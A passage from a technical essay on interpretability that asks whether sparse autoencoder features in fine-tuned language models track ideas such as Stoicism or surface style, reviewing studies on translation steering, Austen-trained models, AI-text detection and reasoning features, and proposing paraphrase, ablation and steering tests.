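The clearest result in the experiment has several possible explanations. Among the 81 tuned-only features, a cluster of eight was active on all 100 passages of children's copy and on only 13 other passages. These features could be tracking a whimsical voice, but they could equally be tracking toys or emoji. The whole corpus has only 100 passages per style, so the children's passages were probably training text. Payroll software advertised in the children's style and a toy advertised in legal boilerplate would separate these explanations, and synthetic copy is easy to produce. The experiment may already include a usable baseline, because the results by style list "Generic Ad Copy" where the description of the corpus lists Gen-Z.

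The tuned-only features formed much cleaner clusters overall, with a silhouette score of 0.439. Blackwell argues that features built during fine-tuning are specialised from the start, while shared features keep their older, more general functions. But any set of features that are each active on a single style will form clean clusters, regardless of their origin. A fair comparison would use shared features that are active on as few passages as the tuned-only ones.

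### A second Stoic

The more relevant experiment would use a different author with a different voice in the same philosophical tradition. Blackwell names this as the next experiment to run, but no results seem to be public. In the talk on the Marcus model, Blackwell also calls the idea that fine-tuning works mainly by reweighting shared features "a hypothesis, not yet a finding".

Tuning a second model on, say, Epictetus and finding similar clusters would show that the method gives similar results on similar books, but not whether a particular feature in the Marcus model tracks Stoicism. Testing that requires running the Marcus model on Epictetus, which fills the cell for author B on Stoicism. George Long translated both Marcus and Epictetus into nineteenth-century English, so a feature that is active in both of his translations could be tracking either Stoicism or Long's style.

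### Two translators of the same novel

Two translations of one novel provide the reverse of Long's case. Like the Bible translations that Liu and colleagues used, they have the same content in the same order, including the characters and speakers, and differ mainly in wording. Comparing them paragraph by paragraph is about as close as real literature comes to changing only the style. For example, one translator of *Pinocchio* writes "The sea plays funny tricks" where another writes "The sea makes extraordinary changes".

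Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, used seven novels, each written in a different language and with two professional English translations. To check that the translators were distinguishable, they first trained a classifier for each novel to label paragraphs as translator 1, translator 2 or machine translation. Accuracy averaged 86%. A classifier that recognised every machine translation but chose at random between the human translators would get 67%. An average of 86% means that the classifiers assigned at least 79% of the human paragraphs to the right translator.

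Translations of the same work can differ in content as well as style, especially between humans and machines. In one passage of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, both human translators have a tiger meeting a hare. The Chinese text in the dataset has a rhinoceros instead of the hare, and so do the translations by all three language models in the study. The humans presumably worked from a different edition. A classifier could use such differences without learning anything about style, and the classifiers were most accurate on this novel, at 98–99%.

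Scalena and colleagues then looked for style inside the models. They put 20 example translations into the prompt, either by a human or by the model itself, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the prompt's last token. The probe used a weighted sum of the activation's entries to predict whether the classifier would judge the coming translation human or machine-made. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it was right about 95% of the time. But the probe treated both translators as one "human" class, so the 95% applies only to telling human from machine translations. The study has no equivalent figure for telling the two translators apart, which is the comparison where the content really is the same.

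The steering experiments did target individual translators. They used existing SAEs and involved no fine-tuning of the models' weights on a translator's work. For 20 paragraphs, the researchers recorded the feature strengths after a human translation and after a machine translation, and kept the 40 features on each side whose strengths were most informative about which was which. While the model translated new paragraphs, they pushed these features towards their typical values for the human. In an additional experiment, they chose the features by contrasting the two translators directly. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the intended translator:

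| Model | No examples | 20 examples in the prompt | Steering, human vs machine features | Steering, translator vs translator features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Steering worked about as well as giving examples, and an automatic measure of translation quality hardly changed. If steering only made the text less machine-like, the two human translators would share the extra probability equally. With the human-versus-machine features, the intended translator got roughly 69% of their combined probability in Gemma 2 2B, 72% in Gemma 2 9B and 53% in Llama. So the Gemma models moved noticeably towards the right translator, while most of the effect in Llama was probably a general shift away from machine translation. Llama had a public SAE for only one layer, and that layer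 may not have been the best one for style.

Some of the movement may come from memorization. When Scalena and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with the translator-versus-translator features, its version of a scene from *Pinocchio* began "The stable was then shut" and went on "He had not eaten for many hours". Both are exact phrases from the intended translator's published version. The features came from other paragraphs, so they can't have supplied these words. In the passage with the tiger, Gemma 2 2B steered in the same way produced "citron", which appears in both published translations but in none of the three unsteered ones. These books were quite possibly in the models' training data, so steering could have made the models recall a particular translation instead of imitating its style. Using a recent translation that no model has been trained on would avoid the problem.

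The classifier can also mistake nonsense for human writing. With steering ten times stronger, one model repeated the word "goodness" over and over, and the classifier attributed the result to a human translator. Scalena and colleagues suggest that the features must correspond to human-like constructions, because strengthening them raises the classifier's confidence that the text is human. A simpler explanation is that the classifier has to pick one of three labels, and it has no label for incoherent text.

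This study makes the crossed design's comparison of two authors on one topic more exactly than any other study here, but it doesn't include the same translators on other books. Each novel has its own pair of translators, so a feature chosen on one translator's *Pinocchio* might reflect that person's English in general or only the choices they made for that book. The study also includes no unrelated text. The translator comparison would be easy to repeat on the Marcus model, because the *Meditations* has many English translations.

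### Models trained only on novels

Another way to study an author is to train a model only on that author's work. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small GPT-style model from scratch on seven works by Jane Austen, about 936,000 tokens. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features at the sixth and twelfth of its twelve layers. There is no original model to compare with, so the idea of a fine-tune-specific feature doesn't apply. Everything the model represents, including ordinary English grammar, comes from Austen.

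To label the features, Mahran and Simbeck wrote or selected 318 sentences on eleven themes, such as marriage, duty, wealth and social class. They labeled a feature with a theme if at least four of its ten most activating sentences belonged to that theme. This threshold is low, since with eleven themes of equal size, a feature whose top ten sentences were random would still get a label about 9% of the time. The strongest features were well above the threshold. One in the last layer had all ten sentences from the "male" theme, and others had six or seven from "female". The best marriage features had five or six.

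These features may track words rather than themes. Sentences about men nearly always contain "he", "his" or "Mr", so a feature for those words would get the label "male" with a perfect score. Gender dominated the top of the rankings in both layers, while society, class, family and reputation were missing. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that the missing themes are spread over many features. That may be right, but we'd also expect this pattern if the SAE had mostly found vocabulary, because no small set of words marks a sentence as being about reputation.

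Several features responded to both marriage and wealth, which Mahran and Simbeck connect to Austen's treatment of marriage as a financial arrangement. A feature for the word "fortune", which in Austen usually means a person's money and comes up when someone considers a match, might get the same two labels. The test sentences could also contribute to the overlap if the ones about marriage mention money.

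Other results don't settle the question. Suppressing the features linked to a theme lowered accuracy on it by 10.7% in the last layer and 0.87% in the middle one, but removing a feature for the word "he" would also make it harder to recognise sentences about men. When Mahran and Simbeck averaged the feature strengths for each theme in the middle layer, every pair of themes had a cosine similarity above 0.89. They read this as overlap between the social ideas, but much of the similarity could come from what all the sentences share, such as their structure and common words. Measuring the same similarity for sentences about the weather would show how much of the overlap has to do with Austen's society.

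The model's output suggests that it learned Austen's style better than her content. One sample is "I shall now go to be at Mansfield", and Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that the output has Austen's tone and phrasing but often no clear meaning. Period prose is therefore a serious rival explanation for any feature in this model, though the model could still have features for marriage or duty.

An expanded version of the study trained a model on 37 novels by ten women and used SAEs at eight layers and 665 short prompts about similar themes. It again found features for gender, family and marriage. A feature that responded to marriage in all ten authors' work could hardly be a habit of Austen's, but the study doesn't report the features author by author, so readers can't tell whether any did this. Even a feature common to all ten might track the English of nineteenth-century novels rather than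 the concept.

Both versions test the author's themes and little else. The Austen study includes no writing on marriage by other authors and no period prose on subjects outside the novels, such as a gardening manual. These controls are harder to build for a model trained from scratch. Austen's works contain 13,902 of the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the other 72% never appeared in training. A modern sentence about a registry office or a joint bank account might leave a marriage feature inactive only because it contains tokens the model wasn't trained on. A fair modern paraphrase would have to use only words that Austen uses.

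### Features that separate human from machine text

Studies of machine-generated text compare authors across topics on a much larger scale, though the "authors" are broad groups. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used human and machine writing from finance, medicine, Wikipedia, Reddit, scientific papers and other domains. The machine texts came from many models, from early ones such as T0 to GPT-4o. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B and an existing SAE, and looked for features that could distinguish human from machine writing.

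A few features in layer 16 did so across most domains. The table shows what happens if we call a text machine-written whenever a given feature is active anywhere in it. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the human and machine classes, with 1 as the maximum:

| Domain | Feature 3608 | Feature 4645 | Feature 6587 |
|---|---|---|---|
| finance | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
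| medicine | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Reddit | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| how-to guides | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| arXiv papers | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, describes feature 4645 as relating to keywords on diabetes. Varying the topic showed that this label was wrong or at least far too narrow, because the feature also helped to recognise machine-written Reddit posts and financial advice. Someone who had only medical texts might well have believed the label.

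Even when a feature clearly isn't a topic, it may have no agreed meaning. Kuznetsov and colleagues read the texts with the highest values for feature 4645 and associated it with long, lively stories full of common phrases. But when they steered with the feature and had GPT-4o compare the outputs, it seemed to make claims more assertive. Feature 3608 has three descriptions that don't match: mathematical expressions on Neuronpedia, odd characters and numbers from manual reading, and sentence complexity from steering.

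Formatting could explain part of the result. Human texts in the collection often had stray spaces before commas or commas at the start of a line, probably left over from preprocessing, and GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text. Kuznetsov and colleagues searched for the features most sensitive to length and to several such oddities. Their list included two of the best features for detecting particular model families, but none of the three in the table. However, a feature was listed only if it was among the ten most sensitive in every domain examined, and the search missed features that the researchers had already found by hand to respond to Markdown formatting. Length could also still matter, since a feature counts as active in a text if it activates on a single token.

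These features track the style of particular models rather than of machine text in general. For older models such as Flan and T0, the scores of the general features fell below chance. Feature 8264, which the researchers associate with repeating the same idea, detected text from GPT-3.5 and later OpenAI models almost perfectly. In the crossed design, a feature can therefore show an author effect with one author B but not with another. Other features worked well only in a single domain, which is an interaction. Feature 14953, for example, was good at detecting machine text about medicine, and it responds to second-person advice such as "You should".

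This is the only study here that fills all four cells, and it does so for many domains, so it is the best evidence that an SAE trained on general text can contain features for a way of writing that survive a change of topic. However, it does not hold the content fixed as the translations do, and the speaker never changes. Chat models usually write as a helpful assistant, so long introductions, confident claims and advice to "you" could belong to that persona as easily as to a style. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that a less formal, more personalised prompt can make machine text harder to detect, but such a prompt usually changes both the persona and the wording. Separating the two would require a model to write as one persona in the style of another, for example as a grumpy novelist in the assistant's tidy prose, and then to do the reverse.

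## Adding words to unrelated text and rewriting the original

Comparisons between authors are limited to existing texts, but researchers can also edit a text and see how a feature responds. They can add an author's typical words to an unrelated text, or restate the author's ideas in different words. George Ma and three colleagues ran both tests on a large scale in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Earlier researchers had found SAE features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, and concluded that these features represent reasoning. But written reasoning also has a recognisable style, with phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to", and the features could be tracking that style instead.

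The same tests can separate an author's ideas from the author's style, but the results of this study may not carry over. None of its models had been tuned on a single author. Stoicism is also a specific subject, unlike reasoning, which can be about anything, and some SAE features seem to track a subject across languages and even in pictures.

### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue

The researchers start with a simplified model of the activation on a passage of reasoning:

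$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which contributes the same amount $a$ every time. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one passage to the next. It spreads evenly and at random over $m$ other directions, and $bg$ has an average squared length of $b^2$. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has exactly one feature for each. The SAE then picks the strengths $z_i$ that minimise

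$$\lVert h - \sum_i z_i v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The best solution moves every part of the activation towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops any part smaller than that. A crosscoder can lose an old direction for the same reason. A large cue survives this easily. The rest of the activation consists of $m$ parts with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{m}$, so the more directions it covers, the fewer parts survive. The theorem puts a ceiling on the squared length that the SAE recovers from them, on average:

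$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the penalty takes 0.25 off every part. A cue of size 1 keeps 0.75 of its size, or 0.56 of its squared length, whatever $m$ is. The variable part starts with a squared length of 1 and does much worse:

| Directions ($m$) | Typical size of a part | Parts that survive | Squared length recovered: ceiling | Squared length recovered: exact average |
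|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 32% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 4.6% | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The exact averages come from a formula in the proof, and they show that the effect is stronger than the theorem's ceiling suggests.

The researchers offer this as motivation for their experiments, and it leaves a lot out. It describes how an SAE with a perfect dictionary would encode an activation, but not how a real SAE learns its dictionary. Most of the SAEs in the experiments also limit the number of active features instead of penalising their total strength. A companion theorem covers SAEs that keep only the $K$ strongest parts. With $K = 64$, though, its upper bound exceeds 100%, and so rules nothing out, unless the variable part covers at least about 1,100 directions.

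The biggest assumption is that the cue is the only thing all the passages have in common. The researchers describe $g$ as differences in phrasing, steps and rhetorical structure between equivalent pieces of reasoning. A feature for reasoning should not depend on those differences. If the passages also shared a stable direction for the reasoning itself, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". Similarly, Marcus Aurelius's Stoicism might have a stable direction, while the archaic style might be spread over many small habits of grammar and vocabulary. The theorem implies that an SAE will tend to keep whatever is constant, but only an experiment can show whether the wording or the ideas are constant.

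### Planting a feature's favourite words

The researchers took 1,000 passages from each of two collections of written reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. They took another 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and cut every passage to 64 tokens. For each SAE, they kept the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between the reasoning and the general text, measured by Cohen's $d$.

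They then found the tokens on which each feature was most active and planted them in 500 passages from the Pile. In the simplest versions they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or swapped them for existing words. Other versions used two-word or three-word phrases, or added the words that usually came before them. They classified each feature by the largest effect among eight versions. The last column of the table gives the range over 14 main configurations, which combine seven model layers with the two collections:

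| Category | Rise in activation ($d$) | Features per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66 |
| partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 |
| weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 |
| context-dependent | under 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 |

In 14 of the study's 22 configurations, planted tokens activate between 45% and 90% of the features. In the other eight, which use three older models and two other ways of ranking the features, the share ranges from 43% to 96%.

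These figures include weak effects, with a $d$ as low as 0.2. The researchers also report the activations themselves for one configuration, layer 22 of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with the mathematics problems. The mean was 417 on untouched passages, 550 on passages with planted tokens and 558 on real reasoning, and they describe the last two as parity. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by the median the planted tokens closed only a little over a third of the gap between untouched passages and real reasoning. A minority of very strong responses must account for much of the rise in the mean.

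The researchers also didn't test the effect of adding other words. They compared the edited passages only with untouched ones. In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the very start was the most effective method for 70% of the features, and any three stray words there might disturb some features. Adding three random words in the same place would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of words.

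### Look-alikes and paraphrases

From each configuration, the researchers took up to 20 features that barely responded to planted words. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and the passages that activated it most, and Gemini proposed an explanation of what the feature detects. To try to separate that pattern from reasoning, Gemini then wrote five look-alikes per round, which have the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases, which keep the reasoning but change the wording. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if Gemini had at least three successes of each kind.

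A look-alike succeeded if the feature's activation rose above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase succeeded if the activation stayed below a tenth of that threshold. For a feature with a maximum of 8, the activation would have to exceed 4 for a look-alike and stay below 0.4 for a paraphrase.

One feature in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was very active on a passage about dividing four bananas between friends and on a text that began "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". It was almost inactive on a paraphrase of the banana passage, "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation." Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects a first-person speaker announcing what they need to do next.

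Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the 14 main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It found none in the other eight configurations either.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini both wrote the test texts and judged the results. Some of the look-alikes arguably do contain reasoning, such as one in which a speaker works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Some of the paraphrases lose the reasoning in the original. One original describes how the writer went about answering a question on trends in AI, but its paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing fast. A feature that tracked reasoning should respond to the bookshelf text and not to the statement about AI, but the test counted both results against the feature.

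An appendix has better evidence, which doesn't depend on Gemini. For the six Gemma 3 layers, the researchers compared the top 100 features from the mathematics problems with the top 100 from the general questions. The two lists shared only 11 to 32 features. If most of these features tracked reasoning in general, the lists should overlap much more.

The researchers limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents across many features. An author's philosophy might likewise be spread over dozens of features, each of which would fail the test.

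Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning features. They report that amplifying such features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer, and that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities. Both findings could be right even if the features track phrases. A model that writes "wait" more often may recheck its work more often. Models trained to reason have also read a great deal of text in that style, so a feature found only in them could come from learning either the reasoning or the style.

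### Is the test too strict?

The researchers call their definition of a genuine feature intentionally strict, and one can object that no feature would meet it. Gemini could try up to 50 paraphrases and needed only three successes for a feature to fail, even if the feature responded correctly to the other 47.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. These features should track meaning better than most, but they were inactive on 7% to 15% of English paraphrases, depending on the layer, even though native speakers had checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. If a feature has a 10% chance of being inactive on each paraphrase, there is an 89% chance that it will be inactive on at least three out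 of 50.

But Gemini usually needed far fewer than 50 paraphrases. The researchers report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% took at most two rounds, or ten paraphrases. At a miss rate of 10%, ten paraphrases would produce at least three successes only 7% of the time. So these features were probably much more fragile than Karne's, at least against paraphrases that Gemini had designed to silence them. The study would be easier to interpret if it gave the share of all paraphrases that silenced the feature, both for these features and for well-understood ones, such as a feature for a famous landmark.

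A feature's activation can also drop to zero for reasons unrelated to style. If an SAE keeps only the most active features, it can discard one because others have become more active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) documents this for rare features in GPT-2, which were kept on a text but discarded on its paraphrase. A Stoicism feature would also be rare in a general-purpose dictionary. Checking its value before the SAE discards features would show whether it had stopped responding or had only been discarded.

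Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply in *Beyond Token Scale*, suggesting that the problem lies partly in training SAEs on single tokens. They averaged a model's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. For each of several kinds of reasoning, they picked one feature and fixed the level at which it counts as detecting that kind. One kind was backtracking, where a writer gives up on a plan and tries something else, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." That example doesn't contain the word "wait", whereas "Please wait by the entrance" does but isn't backtracking.

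After the researchers removed the cue words but kept the backtracking, the chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The chunk-level SAE also mostly did not respond to passages that had the cues without the reasoning. So a single feature can often detect a kind of reasoning even when the wording changes. It would probably still fail a test that looks for three paraphrases on which it doesn't activate, since it misses about a third of them, which is a good reason to report rates instead of a pass or fail.

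Averaging over chunks wouldn't necessarily help with a single author. It favours whatever persists through a passage, and in the *Meditations* "thou" persists as much as Stoicism does. Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE to predict the average activation of a neighbouring chunk, which rewards features for information the two chunks share. Neighbouring passages of Marcus share a translator and a speaker as well as a philosophy, so this training could also reward features that track style.

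### Testing a supposed Stoicism feature

Suppose a feature in the Marcus model has the label "Stoicism". A useful first check is how well a simple word count separates the texts. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found SAE features that distinguished good reasoning from bad, but a classifier based on word frequencies could also do this, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. Much of the difference came from whether the solution was complete. For example, 99% of the good solutions had their final answer in a box, against 69% of the bad ones. A word count would separate the *Meditations* from a cookbook almost perfectly, so a feature's ability to do the same is not evidence that it tracks anything beyond word choice.

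The planting test could use a recipe that begins "Chop the onions and fry them in butter." The researcher changes this to "Chop thou thy onions and fry them in butter." A feature for archaic style should become more active, and a feature for Stoicism should stay off. In a second copy, the researcher puts two ordinary words in the same places to measure the effect of the disruption alone.

Words like "virtue" and "soul" should go in a separate copy of the recipe from words like "thou". If the researcher planted the feature's top tokens, as in the reasoning study, the list might mix the two kinds. A real Stoicism feature might reasonably respond a little to a recipe that mentions virtue, so a rise there wouldn't count against the label the way a rise from "thou" would.

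For the second test, the researcher needs an archaic text with no Stoicism in it and a Stoic claim in modern slang. It also helps to restate the same claim in archaic English. If the feature is active on the original passage from Marcus, these are the predictions:

| Text | If it tracks Stoic ideas | If it tracks archaic style | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If thou wouldst have thy bread rise, set it by the hearth." | off | on | off |
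| "Your boss is gonna be a jerk. How you take it is the only part that's on you." | on | off | off |
| "Thou canst not govern thy master's temper, only thine own judgment of it." | on | on | on |

A feature for the word "thou" would look like the archaic column here. Adding "The baker hath risen ere dawn" would distinguish it from a feature for archaic language, because that sentence is archaic but doesn't contain "thou".

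The archaic restatement also helps with the objection about strictness, because it shows how much the feature drops when the wording changes but the style and the claim don't. Here are some invented activations for a passage on which the feature starts at 8:

| Archaic restatement | Slang restatement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 6.0 | the feature tracks the claim |
| 6.5 | 0.3 | it needs the archaic style |
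| 0.3 | 0.2 | it tracks particular phrases, or any rewording silences it |

Someone who tried only the slang would get nearly the same result in the bottom two rows and might blame the style in both.

One sentence of each kind is far too few. A researcher would want dozens of claims from different parts of the *Meditations*, each in both versions, and people who don't know the feature's activations should check that the rewriting preserved the claims. As with the plumbing manuals, the SAE's training data should also include similar text, or the SAE might encode the slang badly.

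A rewrite can change far more than the researcher intended. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this by having Gemini rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time, then comparing the fraction of that feature's activation that disappeared with the average change in every other active feature. If a slang version lowers the supposed Stoicism feature by 0.9 and the other features by 0.1, the change is specific to the Stoicism feature. If the others also fall by 0.8, the rewrite has replaced nearly everything the model represented about the passage, so the drop is little evidence about this feature in particular.

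### Close negative examples

These edited texts can also improve the automatic scoring of labels. The score depends on the texts where the feature is inactive as well as those where it is active, and a bad label can score well if the two groups are easy to tell apart. In the earlier case, an archaic-English feature has the wrong label, "Stoicism". A judge uses that label to predict whether the feature is active on ten passages from the *Meditations*, where it is, and ten from plumbing manuals, where it isn't. The judge gets all 20 right. If modern essays on Stoicism replace the manuals, the judge will predict that the feature is active on them too and get all ten wrong.

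In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found such passages, which they call close negatives, by searching for sentences similar to the ones that activate the feature. Automatic labelling tends to produce explanations that are too broad, and they found that close negatives are better at exposing wrong explanations. They also split explanations into structured components, because a feature can respond to more than one thing. A label for the Marcus feature could then list "archaic second-person verbs" and "advice to accept what happens" separately, and a researcher could test each one.

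A researcher should include both passages that resemble an author's in meaning and passages that resemble them in wording, since nobody knows beforehand how a feature's label might be wrong. A search for passages similar in meaning to Marcus would find modern Stoic essays, which can show that a feature labeled "Stoicism" actually tracks archaic style. If the label is "archaic English" but the feature tracks Stoicism, the King James Bible can reveal the error, and a search for similar wording would find it.

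## Removing and amplifying features

Most of the tests so far change the text and measure how active a feature is. To find out what a feature does to the output, researchers have to change the feature itself while the model runs.

### Three ways to intervene

Ablation sets a feature to zero by subtracting its contribution from the activation:

$$h' = h - f_i\, d_i$$

Ablating a feature leaves everything else in place, including the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't reconstruct. If the output hardly changes, the model didn't need that feature on that text. Whether ablation can separate the concept from the style depends on the dictionary. In the toy dictionary, the token from the archaic translation had the activation $(3, 4)$, which the SAE encoded as $5d_3$. Ablating that feature leaves $(0, 0)$, which removes both the Stoic and archaic parts. If the SAE had encoded the token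 as $3d_1 + 4d_2$, ablating the Stoic feature would leave $(0, 4)$, which is still fully archaic.

Patching copies a feature's strength from one run of the model, B, into another, A:

$$h_A' = h_A + (f_i^B - f_i^A)\, d_i$$

*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* describes a similar edit to a sentence that begins "When Mary and John". Subtracting a vector for "Mary" and adding one for "Mike" makes the model behave as if the sentence had begun "When Mike and John". These vectors came from labelled examples, not from an SAE. For a Marcus feature, run A could be a modern paraphrase of a passage and run B the original. If copying the feature's strength at the last token from run B into run A makes the continuation archaic, the feature explains at least part of the difference in wording. Patching also uses a strength that the model produces by itself on real text.

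Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

Amplifying a feature can show that its direction can produce an effect, but not that the model normally uses it that way. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives an example similar to archaic English. Activating a classical-Chinese feature while a model continued a modern Chinese text shifted the continuation towards a classical literary style.

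The right value of $\alpha$ varies a lot between models. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) used values of 8 to 14 for most features in Llama 3.1 8B and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma probably needs larger values because its activations are larger. Presa and de Oliveira attribute the difference mainly to the two SAEs having different conventions for the length of $d_i$, but they divide each direction by its length before adding it, so that can't be the reason. Reporting $\alpha$ as a fraction of the activations' typical length would be more informative.

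### Scoring the output for content and style

An intervention can show whether a feature tracks a concept or a style only if the researcher scores the output for both. Suppose steering with a feature makes the model answer a complaint about a late train with "Thou canst not hasten the train, so govern thine own temper." A judge who checks only for Stoicism will conclude that the feature tracks Stoicism, but a classifier that checks only for archaic English will provide equally strong evidence that it tracks archaic English.

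AxBench, the usual benchmark for steering, doesn't distinguish between concept and style. A language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the target concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, but it doesn't rate style. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

For the Marcus model, it would be better to keep three separate scores. A topic judge rates the Stoic content of each reply after someone has paraphrased it in plain modern English, so that "thou" can't influence the rating. A style classifier, trained on archaic and modern versions of the same content, rates the original wording. A third judge rates fluency. The baseline is a set of random features that are about as active as the one under test, with steering vectors of the same length. With invented scores from 0 to 2, the results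 might be:

| Steering with | Stoic content | Archaic style | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| random features | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| feature P | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| feature Q | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| feature R | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| feature S | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

P affects style, Q affects content, and R affects both, so R needs more tests. The scores for S mean very little because the model barely produces sentences. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found that steering with a constant strength often makes a model repeat a single word. A judge may still label such text, as the translator classifier did. When Presa and de Oliveira steered Llama with a random feature, the output was incoherent, but a panel of five language models classified it as expressing "confusion" in six of seven samples.

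Having a larger effect than random features doesn't show that an intervention works as intended either. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied features that distinguish things a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model knows from things it doesn't, hoping to use them to control when the model declines to answer. Steering with the best single feature did nothing. Ablating 200 features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of random sets, but when Claude checked the answers, it found that the ablation had made the model invent more. For things the model knew, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%.

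Testing for a persona requires another score, for who seems to be speaking. *The Assistant in Disguise* sorts features by how steering them changes the characters a model plays. Some features change only the tone. Others give the characters the assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help, without changing their identities, and a few make the characters say they are language models. Multiple-choice questions can also measure a character's attitudes with little influence from how the character phrases things, and *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* uses 32 of them.

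### When nothing happens, and when too much does

A model may still use a feature even if ablating it has no visible effect. Suppose the model is choosing between "thou" and "you", and gives "thou" a probability of 80%. Twelve features each raise the score of "thou" by 0.3. Removing one of them lowers the probability to 75%, and a model that always picks the most likely word will still write the same text. Removing all twelve lowers it to 10%. Someone who tested the features one at a time and compared only the generated text would conclude that none matters.

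Other features may also carry the same information, which could be why removing the contraction-avoidance feature from the Marcus model had so little effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identified 15 features that track names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Together they explained 30.7% of the variance in the activation at the point where the model predicts a name, while the full SAE explained 99.7%. Ablating all 15 would leave most of the activation intact, and some of what remains could also contain information about names.

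Steering a feature that affects only style can also change a reply's topic, because each word the model generates influences the words that follow. Suppose steering a feature for archaic wording makes the model write "thou". The model then predicts the kind of text that usually follows "thou" in its training data, much of which is scripture and moral advice. After a few sentences the reply may be about virtue, and the topic judge will give it a high score. This could have happened with feature R.

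One solution is to give the model fixed replies and measure how steering changes their probability. The model then doesn't generate any text of its own. The replies can cross style with content, as in this table, which has invented changes in the average log-probability per token:

| Fixed reply about the late train | If the feature tracks style | If it tracks Stoicism |
|---|---|---|
| "Thy train cometh at six." | +0.6 | 0.0 |
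| "Thou canst not hasten the train, only govern thy temper." | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| "Your train is due at six." | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| "You can't speed up the train, but you can choose how to take it." | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The modern Stoic reply is the most useful because it has no archaic words that could make Stoic ideas more likely. The method also detects changes in probability too small to affect which word the model picks.

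Some interventions change the factual content of a model's answers, which style can't easily explain. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues found groups of features that are active together for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways. Amplifying groups made it give answers that would be right for a different question, and combining a country group with a relation group changed both parts of the answer. The same experiment is harder to do with Marcus because a Stoic attitude, unlike the name of a capital, has no single correct answer to check.

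### Style in preference training

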